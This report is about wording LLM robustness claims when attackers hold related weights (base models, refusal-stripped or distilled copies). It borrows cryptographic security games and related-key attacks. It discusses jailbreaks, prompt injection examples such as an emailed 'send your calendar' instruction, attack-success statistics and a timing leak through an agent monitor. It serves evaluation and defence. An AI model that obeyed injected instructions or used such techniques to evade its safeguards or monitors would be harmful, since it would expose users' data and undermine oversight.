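# Stating safety robustness claims when attackers hold related model weights

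## Aligned models, their relatives, and what a robustness claim says

A robustness claim is a developer's statement that a language model will keep to the developer's rules even when someone tries to make it break them. This target model almost always has relatives, which are models that share its weights, its training history or its training outputs. Some relatives never had safety training or have lost it. An attacker who studies one of these on a private machine may learn something about the target without accessing it, and tests of the target alone may not cover that attacker.

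### From base model to aligned model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers set the weights in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the stages used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a huge quantity of raw internet text. The resulting base model can continue a text but has had no training in following instructions or refusing harmful ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on a much smaller set of ideal answers. After that, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains the language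 model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an aligned model as one whose outputs follow the rules its developer set. They call a model more robust the more "difficult" it is to make it produce outputs that break those rules, and they concede that the field has no agreed definition of difficulty.

Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so the aligned model is a modified base model. Estimates of how much it is modified vary widely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after RL and found 68.5% to 96% of the stored weights unchanged, but only 6% to 15% after SFT. With a stricter test of equality, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) puts the unchanged share at 36% to 92% for RL and 0.6% to 18.8%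 for SFT. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), however, reports that about 98% of the parameters change in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B, including the RL variant. At the other extreme, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two RL runs in which no weight moved by more than a hundredth of the base weights' standard deviation. Much of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold for counting a weight as changed.

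How far the weights moved is a better measure of change than how many of them changed. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) divided the size of each training stage's change by the norm of the weights it started from (their length as one long vector). In the open Olmo-3 models, SFT moved the weights by about 15% of their norm, while the preference-tuning and RL stages moved them by roughly a thousandth or less. The defensible reading of the claim that an aligned model keeps most of its base model's weights is therefore that it stays close to the base model, though most of the individual weights may well have shifted a little.

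Models with similar weights can still behave differently. Shiromani also measured how much next-token predictions shift for a given amount of weight change. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, shifted them about 400 to 23,000 times as much as a random change of the same size. The test text was ordinary web, chat, mathematics and code, so these figures do not measure refusals, but they help explain how a base model can have weights very close to those of an aligned model and behave quite differently.

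### The family tree

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, draw such derivations as a tree. The base model is the root, each fine-tuned model is the child of the model it started from, and the models on the path back to the root are its ancestors. They keep "sibling" for models with the same parent. A sibling checkpoint, in the looser sense that suits robustness claims, is any other saved state from the target's training run, or another model fine-tuned from the same ancestor. The relatives that an attacker might hold are roughly these:

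| Relative | How it arises | What it shares with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining only | The weights the target started from and much of its internal representation of text, but none of its safety training |
| Intermediate checkpoint | A saved state from the target's own training run | Weights and representations; refusals too, if the save came late enough |
| Instruction-tuned sibling | Separate fine-tuning from the same ancestor | The ancestor's weights and representations, with different instruction and safety training on top |
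| Customer's fine-tune | Further training of the aligned model for a particular task | Most of everything, including whatever refusals the extra training left in place |
| Refusal-stripped model (often "abliterated" or "uncensored") | Editing or retraining of an aligned model's weights to remove its refusals | Weights and representations, without the refusals |
| Distilled copy | Training of another model on the target's outputs | Behaviour; weights only if the copy started from a common ancestor |

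*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) defines relatedness by descent. A model that has been fine-tuned, pruned, merged or quantised (stored at lower precision) still inherits weights from the original, but a distilled student that starts from fresh weights is unrelated to its teacher "even if it mimics the outputs perfectly". The paper's weights-only test separated descendants from imitators without error on language models of about 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For a robustness claim, a distilled copy still counts as a relative, because an attacker who wants to practise attacks before trying them on the target may care more about how the copy answers than about where its weights came from.

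Which model counts as the ancestor depends on which model the claim is about. When a company fine-tunes a public aligned model for its own product, the company's model is the target and the public model is a relative whose weights anybody can download. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement. The paper calls the public model "pretrained", but that model has already had safety training, so evidence about it is not evidence about base models.

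Ogawa and colleagues argue that vulnerabilities pass only from parent to child, because the child starts from the parent's weights. That seems right about inheritance, but an attacker wants to know whether a prompt found on one model works on another, and the order in which the models were made doesn't determine that. An attacker might test prompts on a refusal-stripped descendant of the target just as they might on an ancestor.

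It is also hard to tell which models are related. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights, document no parentage, and that the field for recording it is optional and unverified. A company that builds on a downloaded model may not know its own target's ancestors. Keeping ancestry secret is still weak protection. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that a derived model's answers can stay closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated models. Using token probabilities alone, Ogawa and colleagues identified the right parent 74% of the time, whereas guessing would be right about 17% of the time on a tree of seven models. However, they knew the root and the fine-tuning tasks and had the training examples, which an outsider might not.

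### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, typically by answering a request it should refuse. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the user and aims to misuse the model.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, uses the term for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text, and uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past the model's own safety measures. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the application later reads, and the user may be the victim. A model could refuse every request for a weapon recipe and still obey an instruction hidden in an email, so evidence about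 one kind of attack does not support a claim about the other.

The usual statistic is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour. To measure it, an evaluator needs a set of harmful requests, an attack that rewrites or disguises them, a judge (a person or, more often, another model) to mark the answers, and a budget of tries and computation. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, with one try for each of n requests,

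ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is a request, τ is the attack's transformation of it, L is the target model, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. When the attacker gets several tries per request, evaluators often count the request as a success if any try works. The rate is then the share of requests with at least one successful try, which can be far higher than the share of tries that succeeded.

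### Four words for access

Researchers also describe attackers by their access to the target. With white-box access, the attacker has the full weights and can compute the gradients that many automated attacks use. Grey-box access gives partial signals; Ogawa and colleagues use the term for a service that returns token probabilities but withholds the weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Tan and colleagues use "no-box access" for cases where the attacker sees no response from the target before using the attack.

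Usage of terms such as "grey-box" and "no-box" varies. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. They call an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters a grey-box attacker, and they have no separate no-box class. Readers should check which scheme a robustness claim uses when it includes one of these terms.

### What "near-zero attack success" leaves unsaid

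The strength of a claim that a model shows near-zero attack success depends first on how many requests the evaluators tried. Beyer and colleagues put the commonly used sets at 100 to 500 requests, and cite evaluations with as few as 40. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Even zero successes in 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The choice of requests also matters, because a model will look more robust than it is if its safety training used the evaluation data or data much like it.

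Attackers can try again, so an attack with a 3% success rate per try can still succeed often. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392 this is 98%, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. They took the 392 from a published comparison of two attacks on the open model Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported 89% success for an attack allowed 392 sampled answers per request and 31% for an attack allowed one. In their own experiment on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, they sampled up to 50 answers to each undisguised request, without using any attack, and reached 83% success. An earlier study with the same requests and a similar judge had reported 31% with one answer per request.

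Then there is the judge. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, the expected measurement is

E[ASR] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. When the reported rate is near zero, the main concern is a low true positive rate, since a judge that misses most harmful answers will make an unsafe model look safe. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges over about 5.3 million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, all of which were derivatives of the same Mistral 7B. A judge's errors can therefore differ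 even between close relatives, which makes it harder to compare attacks on a target with attacks on its ancestor.

The strength of the attack may matter most. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak adversaries and then broken by stronger attacks. Beyer and colleagues mention R2D2, a model trained to resist a gradient-guided attack. It resisted other attacks with the same target text fairly well but remained vulnerable to one in which a second language model rewrites the request. A near-zero attack success rate against the attack a defence was built for is weak evidence of how the defence will perform against a different one.

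These gaps all concern the target and the tests run on it, and a careful evaluator can fill them in. The remaining gap concerns what else the attacker has. Chouldechova and colleagues consider attacks prepared on a model L₀ and used on a model L, which they call direct if L₀ = L and transfer attacks otherwise. The term "transfer" therefore doesn't distinguish between attacks prepared on the target's own base model, on a refusal-stripped copy of the target, and on an unrelated model from another company. The access terms also leave out what else the attacker has when an author applies them only to the target. The attacker in Tan and colleagues has no-box access to the target but holds the full weights of the model it was derived from, and they need a second column in their table to record the attacker's access to that model. Cryptographers would include such access in the definition of security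 from the start.

A developer might run an otherwise careful evaluation, with 500 requests, a hundred tries at each, a judge checked by hand, and the strongest known attacks on the target, and still measure a success rate near zero. The following week, the base model appears on a public repository. The results are still accurate, but attackers can now get the weights of a related model. How should the developer word the robustness claim now?

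## How cryptography specifies what an adversary may access

Cryptographers first specify what an attacker may know, hold and query, then claim security against that attacker and no stronger one. This is a long-established practice, and part of the work deals with secrets that are related to each other. For AI models, the same approach would settle the wording of a robustness claim before the base model leaks.

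### The enemy knows the system

Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for army ciphers in 1883. One was that the system should not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key. He reasoned that an army that issues a cipher to many people risks losing a copy in every engagement, and its commanders can't simply agree on a new system during a campaign. Correspondents can at least change a key, though he warned against relying on that too much.

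*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the principle's modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Designers may still keep a design secret, as long as its security doesn't depend on that secrecy.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He answered the objection that the enemy often doesn't by treating uncertainty about the system as part of the key. For example, if a codebreaker is unsure which of three equally likely types of cipher produced a message, the choice of type adds about 1.6 bits to the key, which is very little next to a modern key of 128 bits. Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because the enemy will eventually find out the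 system. More relevant here, he also valued the assumption because it clearly defines what the opponent knows.

### A security game, step by step

Knowing the design is only part of an attacker's position. Attackers can also get a system to do things for them, such as encrypt a message of their choice. Cryptographers specify this with a security game, a contest between a challenger, who holds the secrets, and an adversary, which stands for any attack program at all. The standard example is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. In the version that Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, gives for a university course, it runs roughly as follows:

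1. The challenger picks a random key k and a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The adversary sends two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger encrypts m_b under k and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as its resources allow, choosing each pair in the light of earlier answers.
5. The adversary outputs a guess b′.

The encryption service in step 3 is an oracle, a component that the adversary may query but not open. The adversary's score is its advantage:

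Adv = |Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 0] − Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 1]|

The advantage ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for always guessing correctly. An adversary that guesses b = 1 in 60% of the games where b is 1, and in 40% of those where b is 0, has an advantage of 0.2. Some definitions instead use the distance between the winning rate and one half, which gives half this number. The scheme is secure in this sense if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, meaning it shrinks towards zero very fast as keys get longer.

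This standard rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way. The adversary sends the pair (x, x) and then the pair (x, y). If the two ciphertexts match, b is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The adversary wins every time with two queries, without learning anything about the key. A definition that counted only stolen keys as failures would pass such a scheme, even though anyone watching the traffic could tell when a message repeats.

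### Adding a decryption oracle

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary has a second oracle, which decrypts ciphertexts of its choice. An adversary that could use this oracle to decrypt the challenger's own ciphertexts would beat every scheme, so Wu allows only adversaries that never submit a ciphertext they received from the challenger. They may submit any other ciphertext, including one that differs from the challenger's by a single bit.

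That is enough to break counter mode, a common way of encrypting that is secure in the chosen-plaintext game. Counter mode uses the key to generate a random-looking string and combines it with the message by exclusive or (xor, written ⊕), which flips each message bit where the string has a 1. The adversary sends a message of all zeros and one of all ones, flips one bit of the ciphertext it gets back, and asks for the decryption. The result is the original message with one bit flipped, so it is almost all zeros or almost all ones, and the adversary learns b.

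ElGamal encryption, a public-key scheme, fails in a similar way. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, give a voting example with toy numbers, in which (10, 12) encrypts a vote for candidate 2 and (20, 11) encrypts a vote for candidate 1. Anyone can multiply the pairs element by element and keep the remainders after dividing by 23 to get (16, 17), which decrypts to 3, the sum of the votes. This property lets election officials count votes without decrypting any single ballot. But an adversary that wants to read the ballot (10, 12) can multiply it by its own encryption of 1 to get (16, 17). It may submit this to the decryption oracle because it is a different ciphertext from the ballot, and it can then subtract 1 from the answer to recover the vote.

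In both cases, a secure scheme becomes broken when the adversary's access changes, even though the scheme and the key stay the same. A claim that a scheme is secure is therefore well defined only if it lists the oracles the adversary can query.

### Keys with relatives

The closest precedent for an attacker who holds a related model is the related-key attack, which Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen introduced in the early 1990s. It applies to block ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scramble blocks of fixed length in a reversible way that differs for each key. In a related-key attack, the adversary observes the cipher operating under the secret key K and under other keys with a known relationship to K, such as K + 1, but never sees the keys themselves.

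For about a decade, researchers understood "related" keys mainly through examples. *A Theoretical Treatment of Related-Key Attacks* (Bellare and Kohno, 2003) defined related-key attacks formally as a game. The adversary sends queries (φ, x), where φ is a function that maps keys to keys and x is a block. In the real world, the challenger holds a secret key K and returns E(φ(K), x), the encryption of x under the derived key. In the ideal world, the challenger draws an independent random permutation for every possible key and applies the one for φ(K) to x. The adversary's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two worlds.

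Bellare and Kohno made the set of permitted functions, Φ, a parameter of the definition of security against related-key attacks. Whether a cipher is secure therefore depends on which Φ the attacks are restricted to.

The older Data Encryption Standard (DES) illustrates the definition. In DES, flipping every bit of both the key and the message flips every bit of the ciphertext. An adversary that may use both the key K and its complement can check for this property with two queries, which gives it an advantage of almost 1. An adversary restricted to K can't run this test.

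If the adversary could choose any function φ, no cipher would be secure. Suppose φ maps every key to a fixed key C. The adversary asks the oracle to encrypt a block under φ(K), which is C, and then encrypts the same block under C without the oracle. The two results always match in the real world, but in the ideal world they match with probability 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of possible blocks. The adversary's advantage is therefore at least 1 − 1/|D|, and the attack works on every cipher because it doesn't depend on how the cipher is designed.

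Banning such silly functions is not enough. Suppose the adversary may add any number to the key and may also xor any number into it. Both operations are reversible, and both look harmless. Let the secret key be 0101, which has only four bits, and let the adversary ask for the same block under pairs of derived keys:

| Number used | Key after adding it | Key after xoring it | Ciphertexts | What the adversary learns |
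|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 0100 | Differ | The last bit is 1 |
| 2 | 0111 | 0111 | Match | The third bit is 0 |
| 4 | 1001 | 0001 | Differ | The second bit is 1 |

The adversary sees only the ciphertexts. If a key bit is 0, adding 1 at that position has the same effect as flipping the bit, so the derived keys are equal and the ciphertexts match. If the bit is 1, the addition carries into the next position and the derived keys differ. This comparison doesn't reveal the leading bit, because a carry out of the top position is lost. That leaves 0101 and 1101, and the adversary tries both against one block encrypted under the unchanged key. The attack takes seven queries here and 2k − 1 for a key of k bits, so recovering a 256-bit key takes 511, provided that different keys rarely give the same ciphertext.

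Restricting Φ restores security. If the adversary may only add, two different additions never turn K into the same key, and the trick fails. The same holds if it may only xor. Bellare and Kohno identify two conditions that suffice in general. Two permitted functions should rarely turn a random key into the same key, and a permitted function should rarely produce a key that the adversary could have listed in advance. When Φ consists of all additions, or of all xors, they prove that for an ideal cipher

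Adv ≤ r × r′ / 2^k

where r is the number of related keys the adversary queries and r′ is the number of keys it tries on its own machine. With a 128-bit key, about a million related keys (2^20) and 2^60 keys tried offline, the bound is 2^−48, or roughly one in 280 trillion.

An ideal cipher is a mathematical abstraction, so this result does not prove that AES or any other real cipher resists these attacks. It does show designers that the goal is not hopeless, an assurance they lack when the attacker can use both additions and xors. The bound also grows in proportion to r, so access to related keys reduces security by a calculable amount even when the cipher has no flaw.

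### Related keys in practice

An attacker can get related keys without tampering with anything. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, made each packet's key by joining a short, changing public value to a fixed secret. The keys were therefore related in a known way, and an eavesdropper who collected enough traffic could recover the secret. *Practical Key Recovery Attacks on AES-256 Variants*, by Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues, cites WEP as a system that attackers broke through related-key weaknesses. WEP's designers gave attackers related-key access unintentionally. A company might similarly give attackers related weights by releasing a base model for reasons that have nothing to do with the target model.

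Systems other than WEP also use closely related keys. *The Related-Key Analysis of Feistel Constructions* gives examples from standards for payment cards and mobile phones, whose designers reuse one cipher under such keys for efficiency.

The attacks on AES-256, the version of AES with 256-bit keys, are harder to judge. In 2009 Biryukov, Khovratovich and Nikolić, in *Distinguisher and Related-Key Attack on the Full AES-256*, attacked the full cipher, but only for a class of weak keys. Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009), in *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, then found an attack that works for every key. It takes time and data of 2^99.5 each, which they later improved to 2^99, while trying every key would take 2^256 steps. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, attacked AES without related keys and saved far less work.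 Their attack on the 192-bit version takes 2^189.7 steps, about a fifth of the work of trying every key.

Nobody could run the 2009 attack, though. It takes 2^99.5 encryptions, which would last about 28 billion years at a trillion per second. *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES* (Daemen and Rijmen, 2012) puts the memory required at 2^77 blocks, which is more than two trillion terabytes.

Daemen and Rijmen, who designed AES, focus instead on the access the attack requires. It uses four keys, and the relationships between them are much stranger than adding 1. AES expands its key into round keys, one for each stage of encryption, and the four keys must differ in specific ways partway through that expansion. In effect, someone would have to expand the secret key partway, flip particular bits, and run the expansion backwards to get a new key.

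Daemen and Rijmen tried to write a general rule that would give an attacker this access. Their first rule let the attacker choose freely which bits to flip at certain points in the expansion. They showed that this lets an attacker recover 160 bits of key material with about 500 queries, whatever cipher uses the key, so an attack on AES under this rule would not reveal a weakness specific to AES. They could repair the rule by forbidding the choices that allow this recovery and keeping those that the 2009 attack needs, but they call the result "contrived" and conclude that even the academic interest of the attack is very limited.

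They have an obvious stake in that conclusion, although anyone can check the 500-query argument. Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues, however, argue that a cipher should also withstand related keys because people use it as a universal building block. Bellare and Kohno, writing six years before the attack, list AES among the ciphers designed with the stated goal of resisting related-key attacks.

Daemen and Rijmen seem right about practice, since a system that gives its users independent random keys never provides the access this attack requires. But the argument was possible only because the goal, "resists related-key attacks", did not specify Φ, the set of key relations an attacker may use. If the designers had specified Φ, everyone could have seen at once whether it covered the 2009 attack.

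### Claims that one attack can refute

Stating the adversary's access makes some security claims comparable. A scheme that is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack is also secure against chosen-plaintext attack, because an adversary can always leave the decryption oracle unused. Bellare and Kohno prove something similar for related keys: security against Φ implies ordinary security as long as Φ contains at least one reversible function. Readers can therefore rank two claims when one adversary's access includes the other's, but not when neither includes the other. For example, security against an adversary with a decryption oracle and security against one with related keys are different properties, so a buyer has to ask which kind of access attackers will have.

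Specifying the adversary's access also makes a security claim easy to refute, because a single attack that wins within that access is enough, however many earlier attacks the scheme survived. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in 191 code-breaking tasks for language models. A model submits an attack program, which plays the game against a controller that holds the secrets and answers only the permitted queries. The benchmark then reruns the program with fresh random values to check whether it wins. No judge has to decide whether an answer was harmful enough to count, as one must when measuring a jailbreak's success rate. Two of the models found a way to recover the full key of the cipher SpoC from two oracle queries. Another attack exposed an error in the published proof that KINDI, an encryption scheme, was secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

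The hardness assumptions behind these claims can fail. A large quantum computer would break the one ElGamal relies on. SIKE, a candidate for a quantum-resistant standard, reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process before researchers broke it.

A precise claim can still leave out an attacker who matters. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that translating a program into machine-level code preserves its security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The messaging app Signal uses this program to agree on secret keys. The adversary in the proof may use the program only through its normal interface, and the paper explicitly excludes attackers who measure side effects such as timing or interfere with the processor. If someone stole a key by timing the program, the theorem would still hold, but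 it would not have protected Signal's users. Because the exclusion is explicit, Signal's engineers can look for another defence. A security game for language models would have to be as explicit about which related models' weights the adversary holds.

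## A security definition for an aligned model with known relatives

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a security game for language models. Kohno also co-wrote the 2003 definition of related-key attacks. In the game, a developer trains a model in rounds, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, and flags specify what the adversary may do. The flags can let it see the model after a given round, alter a round's training data, add text to the model's context, or query the finished model. The adversary then chooses a prompt and wins if the model's answer fails to be correct, useful and harmless.

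An adversary that sees the model after pretraining holds the base model, so these flags cover ancestors. They don't cover siblings, refusal-stripped descendants or distilled copies, because none of these is a round in the target's own training. Villa and colleagues also leave out grey-box access. Their score is the adversary's winning rate minus the rate at which the model fails without an adversary. This isolates the harm an attacker causes but doesn't show how much of that harm depends on relatives.

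### The game

The game below is this report's own adaptation, not an established standard. It consists of a target T (the model and any filters around it), a set R of relatives, a mode of access to each model (queries, token probabilities or full weights), budgets for queries and computation, a goal, and a judge.

1. The evaluator fixes all of these and publishes them.
2. The evaluator draws a task at random from the set that defines the goal.
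3. The adversary works with the relatives in any way its access allows. It can retrain a model whose weights it holds, but it can only question a model behind a service.
4. The adversary sends inputs to the target, up to its query budget. Unless its access is no-box, it may adapt each input to the earlier answers.
5. The adversary hands in a result, which may be a text or a record of something the target did, such as sending an email.
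6. The judge marks the result 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

The evaluator can swap steps 2 and 3 to test attacks prepared before the attacker knows the task. An attacker who holds a relative's weights can retrain it to make more relatives, so R should list what the attacker starts with, and the computation budget should limit what they can build from it.

Much of this definition is standard. *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, gives the adversary a limited number of rounds with the target and scores the adversary by the probability that a judge counts the answer as a jailbreak. The adapted game adds the target's relatives and lets the adversary submit a result from any model it holds, because an attacker who wants a text doesn't care which model wrote it.

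### What the target adds, and what relatedness adds

Let S(T, R) be the highest winning rate that any adversary can reach with the target and the relatives, within the stated access and budgets. S(R) is the highest rate with the relatives alone. S(T, U) is the highest rate when the adversary has the target and a set U of unrelated models in place of the relatives. For a fair comparison, the models in U must be as capable as those in R and as willing to answer harmful requests. Two differences then matter:

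Target's contribution = S(T, R) − S(R)

Gain from relatedness = S(T, R) − S(T, U)

The target's contribution is how much less the attacker could achieve if the developer withdrew the target. The gain from relatedness is how much less the attacker could achieve by practising on another developer's model instead of a relative of the target.

The numbers in this example are invented. The relative is the target's base model, whose weights are public, and the attacker has only query access to the target.

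| Goal | R alone | T and R | T and U | Target's contribution | Gain from relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine phishing email | 95% | 97% | 96% | 2 points | 1 point |
| A working attack on well-defended software | 10% | 50% | 48% | 40 points | 2 points |
| A customer's address from the target's records | 0% | 40% | 15% | 40 points | 25 points |

For the software attack, one difference is much larger than the other. The target gives the attacker a great deal of help, but practising on its base model is hardly better than practising on any other model of similar ability. Keeping the base model private would reduce this attacker's success by 2 points. For the customer's address, the reduction would be 25 points, even though the target helps just as much.

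In every row the gain from relatedness is no larger than the target's contribution, and this holds in general if U is as useful as R on its own, so that S(U) equals S(R). An attacker with T and U can ignore T, so S(T, U) is at least S(U), and therefore at least S(R). The gain from relatedness, S(T, R) − S(T, U), is then at most the target's contribution, S(T, R) − S(R). So if the relatives alone already give the attacker nearly all of S(T, R), the gain from relatedness is small.

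A target model can contribute a lot to an attack even if it is unrelated to the attacker's model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that a safeguarded frontier model helped another company's open model close about 40% of the gap in harmful chemistry capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

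An ordinary attack success rate can differ from the figure in the table because it counts only what the target writes. Suppose the target itself writes the phishing email in 60% of attempts with attacks prepared on R, and in 20% with attacks prepared on U. A conventional transfer experiment would report a gain of 40 percentage points, but the attacker gains almost nothing, because they could already get the email from the base model 95% of the time. The goal therefore has to specify whether success means that the target breaks its developer's rules, as in the conventional figure, or that the attacker ends up with more than they could already get, as in the table.

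Nobody can compute S in practice, because it refers to the best possible adversary. Evaluators can only run the attacks they have, so each measured rate is a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. For example, an evaluator who spends a month tuning attacks on the relative and an afternoon on the unrelated model can measure a gain from relatedness even when there is none.

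### "Just use the base model"

An obvious objection to all this is that developers build open aligned models on open base models, so an attacker "could directly use the (already open-source) base model". Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) made this point early, in the ethics statement of *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, as one reason why publishing their attacks would do little harm in the short term.

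In the game's terms, the objection is that S(R) is about as large as S(T, R). That seems right for their text experiments. One target was Vicuna, an aligned version of the open model LLaMA, and the goal was to make it produce particular toxic words in the middle of a polite conversation, but anyone who only wants toxic words can get them from LLaMA.

The objection is decisive when the attacker wants text and already holds a relative that can write it as well as the target. A refusal-stripped model meets the second condition more easily than a base model, which may need some work before it is useful.

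It fails when the target is more capable than any relative the attacker holds. The leaked model might be an early checkpoint, or a distilled copy that never matched its teacher. Carlini and colleagues set aside "much more capable production language models such as GPT-4", to which their attacks did not directly apply. An attacker who wants GPT-4's level of help gets little from a weak open model, except perhaps a way to practise attacks.

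It also fails when the attacker wants something that only the target has. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to try to read a user's emails. No amount of running the base model would reveal what is in the inbox, so S(R) is zero and the target contributes all of S(T, R). Tools are similar, since no copy on the attacker's machine can send a message from the user's account. Trust is similar too. Anyone can write "please transfer your savings to this account", but a customer is more likely to believe it when it comes from the bank's own assistant.

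In these cases the attacker can no longer use the base model as a substitute for the target, but can still use it to develop attacks. Whether those attacks work better against the target than attacks developed on an unrelated model is an empirical question, and the quantity to measure is the gain from relatedness.

Even when a jailbreak produces only text, a developer may have reasons to care about it. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers study adversarial inputs partly to stop real attackers and partly to learn how a system behaves at its worst. Some alignment researchers think a sufficiently advanced model could do devastating damage by misbehaving once. Someone with that worry wants to know whether the target ever breaks its rules, even if the base model breaks them readily. The objection still answers much of the practical concern about jailbreaks of open models, where the attacker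 gets only text that a downloadable relative would write on request. It is much weaker for attacks on agents.

### Security relative to a reference agent

An agent, a language model that can use tools on a person's behalf, needs a different kind of baseline. A useful agent discloses some of its user's data on purpose, so a definition that forbids all disclosure would fail every useful agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference agent. Both carry out the same plan under the same monitor, a program that allows or blocks each tool call, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. A leak here is a pair of secrets that the attacker can tell apart because the same attacker actions lead to different observations. The real agent is relatively secure if each of its leaks is also a leak of the reference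 agent.

In one of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. This doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker would have received the same calendar by sending an ordinary meeting request. If the injected instruction also makes the agent send a password reset code, relative security fails, because no email would have made the reference agent send the code.

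The target's contribution and Dongol's measure subtract different baselines. Dongol subtracts what the agent would disclose if it worked as intended, while the game subtracts what the attacker could do without the target. An attacker who steals the reset code scores on both measures. An attacker who obtains the calendar with an injection scores nothing on Dongol's measure, because Alice has authorised that disclosure, but may score highly in the game. For agents, the game's goal should therefore exclude disclosures that Alice has authorised.

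Dongol's attacker is also stronger than one who holds relatives. It chooses which texts the model will treat as instructions and when the model will obey them. Practising on a perfect copy of the target could hardly give an attacker more control. Dongol proves that a simple defence works against this attacker. The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. Every plan is then relatively secure if each injection makes a single tool call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL.

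Within those limits, a developer with such a monitor doesn't need to know which relatives have leaked. A relative can help an attacker find text that the model will obey, but the theorem already assumes the attacker has found it. This isn't true of defences that depend on the model's own behaviour. Spotlighting, for instance, marks untrusted text so that the model will ignore instructions in it, and Dongol shows that it fails for every marking if the attacker can choose what the model obeys. Its value depends on how hard it is to find text that a real model obeys despite the marks, and related models may help an attacker a great deal with that search.

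The theorem has substantial limits, though. It doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. It covers leaks but not attacks that make an agent do damage without revealing anything. A monitor that blocks every call passes trivially. An agent that must reply to an email after reading it can't if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool.

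Whether the system counts as secure also depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose Alice approves the exact wording of each reply, and an injection tries to send her private data. The monitor blocks the message unless the data happens to match the reply she approved. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing from this, but one who also sees their timing can tell whether the data equals the reply, because a matching message goes out one step early.

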